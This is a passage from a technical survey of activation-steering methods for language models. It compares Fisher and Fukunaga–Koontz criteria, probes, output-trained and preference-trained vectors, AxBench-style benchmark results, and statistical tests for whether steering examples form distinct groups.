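Twenty-three human raters ranked five methods in the same order as the language model did. CCS ranked first mainly because its responses expressed the concept more clearly, though it scored somewhat lower on fluency and relevance. It also kept its advantage in longer conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the mean difference.

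These scores suggest that a correction can improve steering when it removes a confound from the vector, without rescaling what remains. Because they are averages, they don't show whether CCS leaves fewer reversed inputs.

### Fisher's criterion and the Fukunaga–Koontz criterion

Fisher's criterion has another weakness when steering should affect some inputs and leave others unchanged. It accounts for the gap between the two groups' average responses and for the variation within each group, but not for whether the second group's average response is close to zero.

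The Fukunaga–Koontz criterion does check this, because it uses average squared responses:

(average squared response of the target group) / (the same quantity for both groups, added together)

Suppose that along one direction the target inputs respond by 3 on average and the other inputs by 2, with a variance of 0.1 in each group. Along a second direction, the averages are 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.5 in each group. Fisher's criterion gives the first direction a score of 10 and the second a score of 2, so the first ranks higher even though both groups respond along it on average. The Fukunaga–Koontz criterion gives them 0.69 and 0.75, which ranks the second higher, where the other inputs have an average response of zero.

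Its solution also whitens the data, but with the sum of the two groups' matrices of average squared responses instead of the within-class covariance. After whitening, the two groups have the same principal directions. Along each one, the target group contributes a share λ of the summed average squared response, and the other group contributes 1 − λ. The best direction is the one with the largest λ.

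Urquía-Calderón and colleagues also tried Fisher's criterion in their model of particle collisions. The table compares it with the mean-gradient and squared-response directions described earlier, at strengths that shifted the Z boson's mass by similar amounts. The unwanted change is again the average change in the low-mass event counts:

| Criterion | Strength needed | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
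| Mean difference | 0.5 | 36% |
| Fisher | 4 | 72% |
| Fukunaga–Koontz | 2 | 11% |

Fisher's direction needed eight times the strength of the mean difference and caused twice as much unwanted change. Fisher's criterion was unsuitable for the task. A shortage of data can't explain the result, because the gradients had only 256 dimensions and came from a million events.

CCS resembles the Fukunaga–Koontz criterion more than Fisher's. Its scatter matrices also include each concept's displacement, so it penalises a direction along which another concept is consistently displaced from the centre. It uses a difference instead of a ratio, which avoids inverting a matrix but requires choosing r.

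Like the top singular vector, the Fukunaga–Koontz criterion does not depend on the sign of a response. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues set the direction's sign using the average gradient, which determines which way the group moves overall but does not ensure that every member moves that way. Even in their successful runs, the Z boson's peak widened as it moved, which they attribute to individual events responding by different amounts.

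## Directions learned by optimisation

Researchers can train a direction instead of computing it with a formula. They start with some vector and adjust it step by step to lower a loss, which measures how well the vector performs. One family of methods trains a classifier, often called a probe, to tell positive activations from negative ones, and uses the classifier's weights as the vector. The other adds the vector to the activations during training, and the loss depends on what the model then writes. Both families give some examples much more weight than others, and the gradient of the loss shows which ones.

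### Classifiers trained on activations

For contrastive pairs, the loss for logistic regression is

average of log(1 + exp(−w·δᵢ))

where w is the weight vector and δᵢ is the activation difference of pair i. The loss is small when the positive text of each pair scores well above the negative one. Each step of gradient descent adds to w a multiple of

average of pᵢδᵢ, where pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(w·δᵢ))

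Here pᵢ, the weight on each pair, is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong ordering of that pair. When w is zero, pᵢ is 0.5 for every pair, so the first step is along the mean difference, as Im and Li noted. In later steps, a pair with w·δᵢ = 4 has a weight of 0.02, while a pair that the classifier still orders wrongly has a weight above 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the current direction fits worst.

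The size of this effect depends on regularisation, a penalty that keeps w short. The next table gives the direction that minimises the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the toy dataset, where seven differences are (2, 0) and three are (−1, 2).

| Penalty λ | Effect on the seven | Effect on the three |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.76 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
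| Approaching 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

With a very large penalty, the result is the mean difference. With almost no penalty, the result is (0.55, 0.83), the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest effect on any example as large as possible. In this limit, each of the three examples has exactly twice the weight of each of the seven. Correcting for the spread of the differences also gave the maximum-margin direction.

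The proportions of the two groups no longer matter in the limit. A single pair at (−1, 2) among a thousand at (2, 0) would eventually pull the direction just as far, though it would not change a median. This is an attractive compromise if the three examples are a real group, and it requires no group labels. But if they are bad data, the direction is 56 degrees off, about twice the error of the mean difference, and the effect on the seven valid examples falls from 2 to 1.11.

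Mislabelled pairs can do even more damage when there are many dimensions. Suppose 250 pairs follow the earlier noise model with a norm ratio of 4, and all the errors are at right angles to one another and to the true mean. If every label is correct, the maximum-margin direction matches the mean difference, and its cosine with the true mean is 0.97. If 25 pairs are mislabelled, the mean difference still has a cosine of 0.96, but the maximum-margin direction's cosine drops to 0.29. The classifier can only fit a mislabelled pair by using the noise specific to that pair, so each mislabelled pair gets about seven times the weight of a correct one. A stronger penalty or stopping training early would bring the direction back towards the mean difference.

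A linear support vector machine is trained directly to have a wide margin. Its usual loss is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so only the remaining examples, the support vectors, determine the direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared learned directions with the mean difference in Gemma 2 9B and found cosines of 0.86 for logistic regression, 0.80 for a support vector machine and 0.70 for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares.

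*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, found that logistic regression and linear support vector machines consistently detected concepts best, as accurately as non-linear classifiers. But it found that optimised directions risk overfitting to redundant features in simpler datasets, where directions computed from simple statistics may be closer to the true one.

### Vectors trained on the model's output

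A classifier's loss doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation. To train on the output instead, researchers run the model with h + αv in place of each activation h and compute the loss from the probabilities of the next tokens. For a multiple-choice question, let mᵢ(v) be the logit difference with steering. The loss is then

average of log(1 + exp(−mᵢ(v)))

For a small vector v, the logit difference mᵢ(v) is approximately mᵢ(0) + v·gᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient. A training step therefore moves v along the average of the gᵢ, each weighted by the probability that the steered model still gives the wrong answer.

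The toy model depends on the assumption that each activation difference can substitute for this gradient. The main theoretical advantage of output training is that it uses the gradient itself. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues for training on outputs because directions computed from activation differences may not align with the target behaviour.

The weights now depend on how the model behaves before steering. Suppose the gradients equal the toy differences, and the model already prefers the target answer on the seven by a logit difference of 4 but is undecided on the three. The weights start at 0.02 for each of the seven and 0.5 for each of the three. The first step then points along (−0.38, 0.92), which has an effect of 2.23 on the three and −0.77 on the seven. The seven become reversed inputs, although their probability of the target answer is so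 high that a small push barely changes it. If training lowers their logit difference much further, their weights rise and later steps start to counteract the drop.

When the target is a longer response, the usual loss is the language-modelling loss:

−Σ log p(yₜ | the prompt and earlier tokens, with steering)

where yₜ is the token at position t of the desired response. The gradient with respect to the logit of yₜ has size 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 thus contributes 0.99, and a token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1. Most of the weight goes to tokens that the model would not have written by itself, such as the words that express an unusual concept.

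### Preference losses

Preference losses compare two responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The method in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, called BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation), uses the quantity

Δ = log [p_steered(y⁺) / p_steered(y⁻)] − log [p(y⁺) / p(y⁻)]

where y⁺ shows the behaviour and y⁻ does not. This is a steering effect, with the log-odds of the two responses as the outcome. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Training also uses the vector with a negative sign, in which case the two responses swap roles.

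The weight on each pair is proportional to σ(−βΔ). Before training, Δ is zero for every pair, so all pairs have equal weight regardless of how likely the desired response was. Later, pairs with smaller steering effects get more weight, and pairs that steering moves in the wrong direction get the most. This loss targets inputs that respond badly more directly than the other losses here.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model keeps the vector from producing drastic changes. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is very unlikely without steering. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), drops the comparison and divides each response's log-probability by its length. It also multiplies the term for the desired response by

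max(log p(y⁻) − log p(y⁺), 1)

where both probabilities come from the unsteered model. If the ordinary response has a log-probability 50 higher than the desired one, the factor is 50. RePS therefore puts extra weight on pairs whose desired response the model finds unnatural. In a contaminated dataset, these could include some of the bad pairs, since a response that doesn't belong with its prompt would also be unlikely.

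### AxBench in 2025

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of these families, *AxBench*. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 72 positive and 72 negative training examples per concept. For steering, they tried 14 strengths on ten new instructions, used five of them to choose the strength and scored the responses to the other five. The steering score runs from 0 to 2, as in the planted-topic test. The detection score is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

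AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. During training, the method projects each activation onto the vector and uses the average of the largest projections as the steering strength. It minimises the language-modelling loss plus a penalty on the remaining projections.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
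| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on output at fixed strength | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but its steering score was less than half as high. This is further evidence that a direction that separates examples well doesn't necessarily steer well. Some of the gap could come from the benchmark multiplying each candidate strength by the largest projection of any activation onto the direction. A probe that avoids directions with large variance will tend to have smaller projections, and so steer more weakly.

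The data may also have disadvantaged the mean difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, while the Gemma model wrote the negative ones in response to a different set of instructions. The mean difference therefore includes any consistent difference in style or topic between the two sets of responses.

The worst result came from a vector trained on the output, although this approach should work better in theory. The language-modelling loss does not explain the vector's score of 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, because Wu, Yu and colleagues reached 0.663 there with the same loss by drawing a random steering strength at each training step and tuning the other settings more thoroughly.

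Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the strength along with the direction rather than searching for it afterwards. The optimiser Adam changes each number in the direction v by roughly a set amount per step, and the strength multiplies that change before it reaches the activations, so if the strength is too small, training hardly affects the model. Bao and colleagues derive that the initial strength should grow with the square root of the activation's dimension, and that the learning rates for strength and direction should vary inversely. This raised the score from 0.663 to 0.736.

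Two vectors trained with the same loss on the same concepts differed by a factor of nine, more than the gap between most estimators. A comparison between "the mean" and "a learned vector" is therefore partly a comparison of training recipes.

### Later results on AxBench

Several later methods add different vectors to different inputs. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs steering vectors for another model. One version takes only a description of the concept as input, so it produces one vector per concept. Another also takes the model's activations on the user's prompt, so its vector changes with the prompt.

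Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use a fixed direction at each layer but compute a separate strength for every token from its activation. They train both to reproduce the activation changes that a successful steering prompt causes. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network that moves each activation in three small steps, and the direction can change at each step.

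The table gives scores at layer 20, on concepts that the methods saw in training and instructions that they did not.

| Method | Same vector for every input? | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Yes | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Hypernetwork, concept only | Yes | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| Language-modelling loss, random strengths | Yes | 0.568 | 0.788 |
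| RePS | Yes | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Hypernetwork, concept and prompt | No | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Token-specific strengths, all layers | No | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Three-step network | No | 1.025 | 1.185 |

On this task, BiPO scored 0.173 on the smaller model, slightly below the mean difference, and 0.217 on the larger model, well below the mean difference. Its weighting scheme did not help, although it looks well suited to disagreement between examples.

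Training on outputs clearly improves a single vector, but all three methods in this table that beat prompting vary the intervention. The improvement isn't due only to this variation. For example, the three-step network has 97.6 million trained parameters for Gemma-2-2B and learned from 16,000 concepts. It scored 1.015 and 1.113 on concepts absent from its training, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting.

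Some fixed vectors have beaten prompting in other settings. Bao and colleagues added a vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Trained with a preference loss, the vector scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, against 0.698 for prompting, and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, against 1.060. But it scored only 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075 for prompting. RePS also scored lower than prompting on the newer Gemma-3 models, with 1.230 against 1.486 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.269 against 1.547 on the 27-billion-parameter model.

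Better selection of existing directions can also help. Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of directions, but choosing among them by their automatically written labels scored only 0.165 in the original benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched the directions to human-chosen tags on forum posts and tuned the strength for each. Their results came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which trains a small change to the model's weights, but stayed below prompting.

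*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained two kinds of small add-on to Gemma-2-2B for each of the 500 concepts. A "shift adapter" scored 0.867 and a LoRA scored 0.914. LoRA scored only 0.64 in the original benchmark, which again suggests that early scores for trained methods partly reflected poor tuning.

### The mean difference and a probe on ASTEER

AxBench's large gap between the mean difference and a probe doesn't appear consistently elsewhere. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on ASTEER, a dataset of 1.42 million steered responses. ASTEER covers three models, 50 prompts and 150 concepts, which range from formatting, such as emoji use, to personas and topics. For each concept, they computed both vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative texts.

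GPT-5-nano labelled each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the response didn't answer the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). Fan and colleagues left out prompt-concept pairs that already succeeded without steering.

| Model | Success rate, mean difference | Success rate, probe |
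|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The mean difference was clearly better on Qwen, and the probe was slightly better on the other two models. These differences are hard to interpret because the rates appear to be averages over all the strengths tested, which were 45 strengths for the mean difference and 18 for the probe. A method's rate then depends on how many of its strengths fall in the useful range. On Qwen and Gemma, the probe needed strengths about 20 times larger than the mean difference did. It would be fairer to compare the methods using the best strength for each method and concept, with those strengths chosen on separate prompts.

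The type of concept often mattered more than the estimator. With the mean difference on Gemma, for instance, the success rate was 12% for surface features such as formatting but 30% for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question. The best steering strength also varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Fan and colleagues also used the dataset to train a predictor of steering failures.

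### Does learning resolve the disagreement?

If a single direction helps every group, training can find it without group labels. The toy dataset has such directions, and logistic regression finds one. But if the two groups were at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), no direction would help both. With a 7:3 split, logistic regression would converge to a vector with an effect of 0.85 on the larger group and −0.85 on the smaller one, and more training would not change this.

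The clearest evidence that a fixed vector can be the limiting factor comes from Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments on formatting instructions, such as requests for a particular number of sections. They trained both of the following interventions at one layer with the same language-modelling loss:

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Token-specific strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 12% | 12% | 63% |
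| Gemma-2-2B | 11% | 11% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 7% | 19% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 13% | 66% |

The percentages show how often the response followed the instruction, which was absent from the prompt. The fixed vector had almost no effect in three of the four models, while letting its strength vary from token to token made a large difference. The overall strength was 1 in both cases, so a fixed vector with a tuned strength might have done better.

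For personality traits, a fixed vector worked much better, and training usually improved it. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its responses had a coherence score of 80 out of 100, then measured how strongly they showed the trait. On two Llama models, the mean difference scored 46 and 50, while a vector trained on the language-modelling loss scored 73 and 88. On Qwen2.5-7B, the trained vector scored lower than the mean difference, 70 to 75. At the higher coherence score that prompting reached, all the trait scores were lower, but the trained vector scored higher than the mean difference on Qwen too, 52 to 35.

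They also trained fixed vectors with a squared-error loss to match the activations produced by a steering prompt. If the loss covered only the steered layer, the best vector would be the mean difference between prompted and unprompted activations. Their loss also covers all later layers, so the best vector also depends on how those layers process the change. On the two Llama models, these vectors scored 79 and 89, slightly above those trained on the language-modelling loss.

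Small training sets are another limitation. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that some vectors trained on one example worked on many other inputs, but their effectiveness varied widely with the choice of example. The toy dataset shows how this can happen. A vector trained on one of the seven has an effect of −1 per unit length on the three, and a vector trained on one of the three has an effect of −0.89 on the seven. Testing each vector on a few validation inputs, as the post suggests, would reveal the problem only if those inputs came from both groups.

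A larger training set doesn't help with kinds of input it leaves out. Bao and colleagues measured accuracy on school maths problems while steering Gemma-2-9B towards unrelated concepts. The model solved 93% of the problems without steering, but only 4% to 9%, depending on the loss, with a trained vector added at every token. Restricting the vector to four prompt tokens raised accuracy to about 67%, and prompting instead of using a vector gave 89%. The training loss depends only on the probabilities of the training responses, so it doesn't penalise lost accuracy on other tasks.

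## Whether the examples form distinct groups

Where no single vector can help every example, separate vectors might, but only if the examples really form groups. Low directional agreement doesn't show that they do, because at least three patterns can cause it:

- One direction plus noise: every difference is the same vector plus an independent error.
- A continuum: the true direction changes gradually from example to example, with no gaps.
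- A mixture: each example belongs to one of several groups, and each group has its own direction.

Suppose all the differences have the same length. A directional agreement of 0.64 can then come from a shared direction plus noise that is 1.2 times as long and spread over many dimensions, from a continuum of directions spread evenly over a half circle, or from two equal groups 101 degrees apart. The average pairwise cosine is also the same in all three cases, about 0.41.

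As in the toy dataset, the pairwise cosines are all close to 0.41 for noise, either 1 or −0.19 for the mixture, and anywhere between −1 and 1 for the continuum. But real examples have noise on top of any other pattern. If the noise is three times as long as each example's own direction, the mixture's two values shrink to about 0.10 and −0.02. If that noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the cosines have a standard deviation of only about 0.016, so two peaks remain visible. With noise in only 50 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.14 and the peaks merge.

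If the examples lie on a continuum, there is no correct number of groups, so a vector that changes gradually with the input would suit them better than one average or one vector per group.

### Clustering finds clusters in any data

The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any groups. On the half circle, k-means with k = 2 returns two clusters whose average directions are 90 degrees apart.

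The silhouette score, which measures cluster quality, can also mislead. It compares an example's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all examples, and its maximum is 1. Points spread evenly along a line contain no groups, but cutting the line in half gives a score of 0.63. Two real groups in thousands of dimensions score only about 0.18 if their means are as far apart as a typical example is from its own group's mean. A score therefore means little unless we compare it with the score for ungrouped data with the same spread.

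Examples can also point at nearly right angles to each other without forming distinct groups. Under the noise model from earlier, two single differences have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + r²), where r is the norm ratio. At a norm ratio of 4, this is 0.06, so most pairs of examples are almost at right angles even though they all share one true direction.

### A test for groups

A test for groups needs to rule out both noise and a continuum, and then show that the groups matter for steering:

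1. Scale every difference to length 1. Otherwise k-means may separate strong examples of the behaviour from weak ones that point the same way.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions, for example by keeping the first 10 or 20 principal components.
3. Split the pairs into two random halves and cluster the first half.
4. Cluster the second half separately, and check whether its group means match those of the first. Assigning its examples to the nearest mean from the first half would be circular, because examples assigned to a mean tend to point towards it even in pure noise.
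5. Simulate many datasets from a single group with the same covariance, process them in the same way, and check whether the real clusters are tighter and more reproducible.
6. Compute a vector for each group and test it on new inputs from every group. Each group's vector should steer its own group better than a shared vector of the same length does.

In the toy dataset, the seven's own vector has an effect of 2 on them, compared with 1.76 for the shared mean. For the three, the corresponding effects are 2.24 and 0.08. (Researchers can also define groups by their steering effects instead of by their activations.)

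The second step can lose a small group. Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, apply a known result about mixtures whose noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. With d dimensions and n examples, the leading components contain information about a group difference only if

(variance the group difference adds) / σ² > √(d/n)

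For 4,096 dimensions and 250 pairs, the threshold is about 4. A group with share p whose mean lies a distance D from the mean of the rest adds a variance of p(1 − p)D². A 10% minority therefore has to be 1.7 times as far from the rest as one of two equal halves to add the same variance. Even when the added variance is twice the threshold, the leading component has a cosine of only 0.5 with the true line between the groups.

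If noise were spread evenly and the norm ratio were 4, two equal groups would cross the threshold once the distance between their means reached about a quarter of the length of the mean difference. But real variation is not spread evenly, and differences in wording or answer format may take up the leading components before any difference between groups does.

The fifth step is needed because clusters can be reproducible even when the examples form a single group. If that group is a long, thin cloud, k-means will cut it across the middle in both halves of the data, and the group means will match.

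### Comparing clusters with a single group

SigClust, a test from 2008, is a standard version of the fifth step. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) describes it and extends it to trees of clusters. SigClust divides the data into two clusters and computes the cluster index, which is the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's mean, divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. It then simulates datasets from a single multivariate normal distribution, clusters each one, and calculates how often the simulated index is lower than the real one. Shifting or rotating the data doesn't change the index, so the simulation needs only the variances along the principal axes.

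Those variances are hard to estimate when there are more dimensions than examples, a case that *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) addresses. Overestimating the largest variance makes the simulated clouds too elongated, so they look too clustered and the test may miss real groups. The test also has difficulty with small minorities, because two-cluster k-means tends to prefer clusters of similar size. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) develops a version for them.

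The same comparison works for reproducibility. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) measures how well clusters carry over between datasets, and compares this score with scores from 200 datasets drawn from a normal distribution with the sample's mean and covariance.

However, rejecting a single normal distribution doesn't establish that there are groups. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) notes that uniform or heavy-tailed data may not count as one cluster under SigClust's definition. In one dimension, the cluster index is 0.36 for a normal distribution and 0.25 for a uniform one, so evenly spread data looks more clustered than the single normal group that SigClust simulates. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) instead simulates from a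 distribution that has a single peak but need not be normal. This is a better comparison for steering, where a continuum is a serious possibility.

Groups can also pass every statistical test and be unrelated to the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found two real groups of 350 differences, but the groups came from Yes and No answers. Researchers should therefore compare the clusters with everything they know about the examples, such as answer letter, topic, length and source. They can correct for answer letters directly by running each question with the letters both ways round and averaging the two differences before clustering.

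### Clusters of activations and clusters of differences

Activations can form clusters even when the differences between paired positive and negative activations don't. Suppose the negative activations form two topic clusters, at (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the behaviour adds (1, 1) in both. The positive activations then cluster at (11, 1) and (1, 11), but every difference is (1, 1), so one vector fits every example. The differences can also form clusters when the activations in each class don't, for example if the negative activations are widely scattered and the behaviour adds one of two small vectors.

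*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters the activations of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each selected head, the method divides the positive activations into two to six clusters and the negative ones into the same number. It then matches each negative cluster with one positive cluster and subtracts their means, which gives one direction per match. Of all the possible matchings, it chooses the one whose directions are most similar to one another. In the example with two topics, this would correctly find (1, 1) twice, whereas the wrong matching would give (11, −9) and (−9, 11).

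During steering, the method picks one of these directions for each activation, using one of two rules. The first picks the direction best aligned with the activation, and the second picks the direction of the nearest cluster. Wang and colleagues tested both rules on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Averaged over six models, the alignment rule raised this score by 34% over the unsteered model, the nearest-cluster rule by 29%, and a single mean difference per head by 16%.

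These gains are good evidence that choosing a direction for each input can help, but the evidence for distinct groups is weaker. Wang and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions and show density plots with several peaks, but they don't compare these plots with data simulated from a single group. They also chose the number of clusters by steering score. When they tuned on all the test questions, the best number for Gemma 2 9B was six with the alignment rule and two with the nearest-cluster rule. If the activations fell into natural groups, the number of groups shouldn't depend on the rule.

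Wang and colleagues also tried dropping the matching and using the nearest positive and nearest negative cluster for each input. This scored lower than the nearest-cluster rule on all six models. When they also used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters for each head and class, scores fell again on all six. So the method worked best with directions chosen to agree with one another, rather than with the clusters that had the best silhouette scores.

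### MAST's visual tasks

*MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) steers models that answer questions about images. The four tasks are judging spatial relations, counting objects, comparing distances and comparing depths. For each task, MAST divides 128 examples into five clusters according to the model's activation just before it answers, so the clusters group prompts rather than differences. It represents each cluster by its medoid, the example closest to the others in the cluster. For a new question, it finds the three most similar medoids and combines steering directions from their clusters.

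On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, MAST raised average accuracy over the four tasks from 50.9% to 68.0%, while the ordinary mean difference lowered it to 49.7%. On Qwen2-VL-7B, MAST raised accuracy from 77.4% to 80.8%, and the mean difference had no effect.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to separate clusters with conflicting directions. They report separability scores of 0.14 to 0.19 for the clusters within each task. If these are silhouette scores, they could come from real groups in a high-dimensional space or from an arbitrary division of a single cloud of points. Chen and colleagues don't compare these scores with simulated data.

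The evidence about directions has the same problem. The differences of the five medoids have an average pairwise cosine of 0.03 for distance, 0.06 for depth, 0.22 for spatial relations and 0.36 for counting. For distance and depth, the differences are almost at right angles to each other, but each comes from a single example, and a norm ratio of 4 to 6 would produce such cosines without any groups. One medoid for spatial relations has cosines of −0.08 to −0.40 with the other four. Evenly spread noise would not explain this, but the answers are option letters, so that example may have a different letter as its answer.

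The pooled mean is closer to the cluster directions than this suggests. Its average cosine with them is between 0.36 and 0.65, depending on the task. Chen and colleagues describe the leading singular direction of the unclustered differences, not the mean, as nearly orthogonal to each cluster's direction.

They also report that no cluster needs more than 17 directions to capture 90% of its variation, and contrast this with the activation's 4,096 dimensions. But a cluster has about 26 examples on average, and after subtracting their mean, 26 differences can span only 25 dimensions. Pure noise would need about 23 directions to reach 90%, so the relevant comparison is with 23, not 4,096.

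The results with more clusters are another reason to doubt that the examples form distinct groups. Average accuracy on the validation questions was 67.7% with five clusters per task and 72.9% with 64, which leaves two examples per cluster. With clusters that small, MAST is closer to looking up similar examples than to identifying groups. Chen and colleagues kept five clusters because accuracy on distance fell from 43% to 21% with 64.

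### Clusters of the differences themselves

In *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, Kayan and Zhang (2025) run k-means on the differences between a model's activations on maths problems followed by "Let's think step by step" and its activations on the same problems without that phrase. They treat the cluster means as prototypes of different reasoning strategies. For a new problem, they project the model's activation onto each prototype and add the projections to get the steering vector.

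On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B solved 68% without steering, 74% with the mean difference and 78% with this method. But the prototypes are only 8 to 22 degrees apart (cosines of 0.93 to 0.99), so their sum points in nearly the same direction for every problem and varies mainly in length. The improvement may therefore come from varying the steering strength, and such small angles are weak evidence of distinct strategies. All the pairs contain the same added phrase, which would itself keep the directions close together.

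*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* gives the best evidence that the disagreement between examples is more than noise. It uses five pairs of instructions for every question, which makes it possible to measure whether the differences for one question consistently point in a direction of their own. Averaged over 20 concepts and three models, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the other 42%.

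Noise alone would give the question a share of about 20%, because an average of five noisy directions still varies. After correcting for this, the question accounts for roughly 30%, the instructions for 19% and the combinations for 51%, though this design can't separate the combinations from noise. The question's effect therefore seems real, and it was fairly consistent between models. Humour and sycophancy depended strongly on the question, while hallucinating and moralising did not. Concepts with a larger question share tended to reach lower steering scores, even after an extensive search over layers and strengths (rank correlation −0.40).

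This shows that the direction changes with the question, but not whether it changes gradually or in jumps. The study clustered the instruction pairs but not the questions. Its pilot test supported leaving out the disagreeing pairs for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

### Overlapping components

Examples may also differ without belonging to exclusive groups. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) treat each activation difference as a sum of several components that many examples share. They pair each token's activation in biomedical questions and answers with the most similar activation in general ones. They then train a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from 16 directions, using about four at a time and only positive weights.

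At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, four of the directions passed a filter based on relevance, consistency of effects and overlap. They corresponded to cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on 128 general instructions, had a language model name the concept each response had gained, and computed the average similarity between those concepts. The average was 0.33 for the four directions and 0.21 for the mean difference. They also applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences and found that part of this advantage came from the filter.

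If this description is right, k-means is the wrong tool. There are 1,820 ways to choose four components from sixteen, and k-means would need a separate cluster for each. It is unclear how far the result applies to a narrow behaviour, since a contrast between biomedical and general text combines many concepts by design.

### Better steering doesn't prove that there are groups

Using separate vectors improves the fit even when the examples form a continuum with no distinct groups. In the half circle, a single vector has an average cosine of 0.64 with the differences. Cutting the arc into two equal parts, each with its own vector, raises the average to 0.90, and cutting it into four raises it to 0.97. With a true mixture of two groups, all of the improvement would come from adding the second vector.

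The published results look more like a continuum than distinct groups. MAST's average accuracy was highest with 64 clusters per task, the most that Chen and colleagues tried. On Llama 2 7B, the gains from Wang and colleagues' method were modest with few clusters and peaked at five or six. Neither pattern is decisive, because overlapping components or many small groups could also produce it. None of these studies both includes a comparison with ungrouped data and tests each group's vector on every group. The evidence supports directions that depend on the input, but distinct subpopulations within one concept are a plausible but unproven explanation.

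### Separate vectors have fewer examples each

Even if the groups are real, separate vectors may steer worse because each is an average of fewer pairs. Suppose there are 250 pairs with a norm ratio of 4. By the earlier formula, the shared vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the true shared mean. The table shows how far that mean must be from a group's true direction before a separate vector estimates that direction better than the shared vector does, assuming every example is in the right group.

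| Pairs in the group | Cosine of the separate vector with the group's true direction | Angle beyond which it beats the shared vector |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.94 | 13° |
| 50 | 0.88 | 25° |
| 25 | 0.79 | 36° |
| 10 | 0.63 | 49° |

A group of 25 pairs therefore needs a large difference in direction to justify its own vector. With less noise, a smaller difference is enough. At a norm ratio of 2, the required angle for 25 pairs is 18 degrees.

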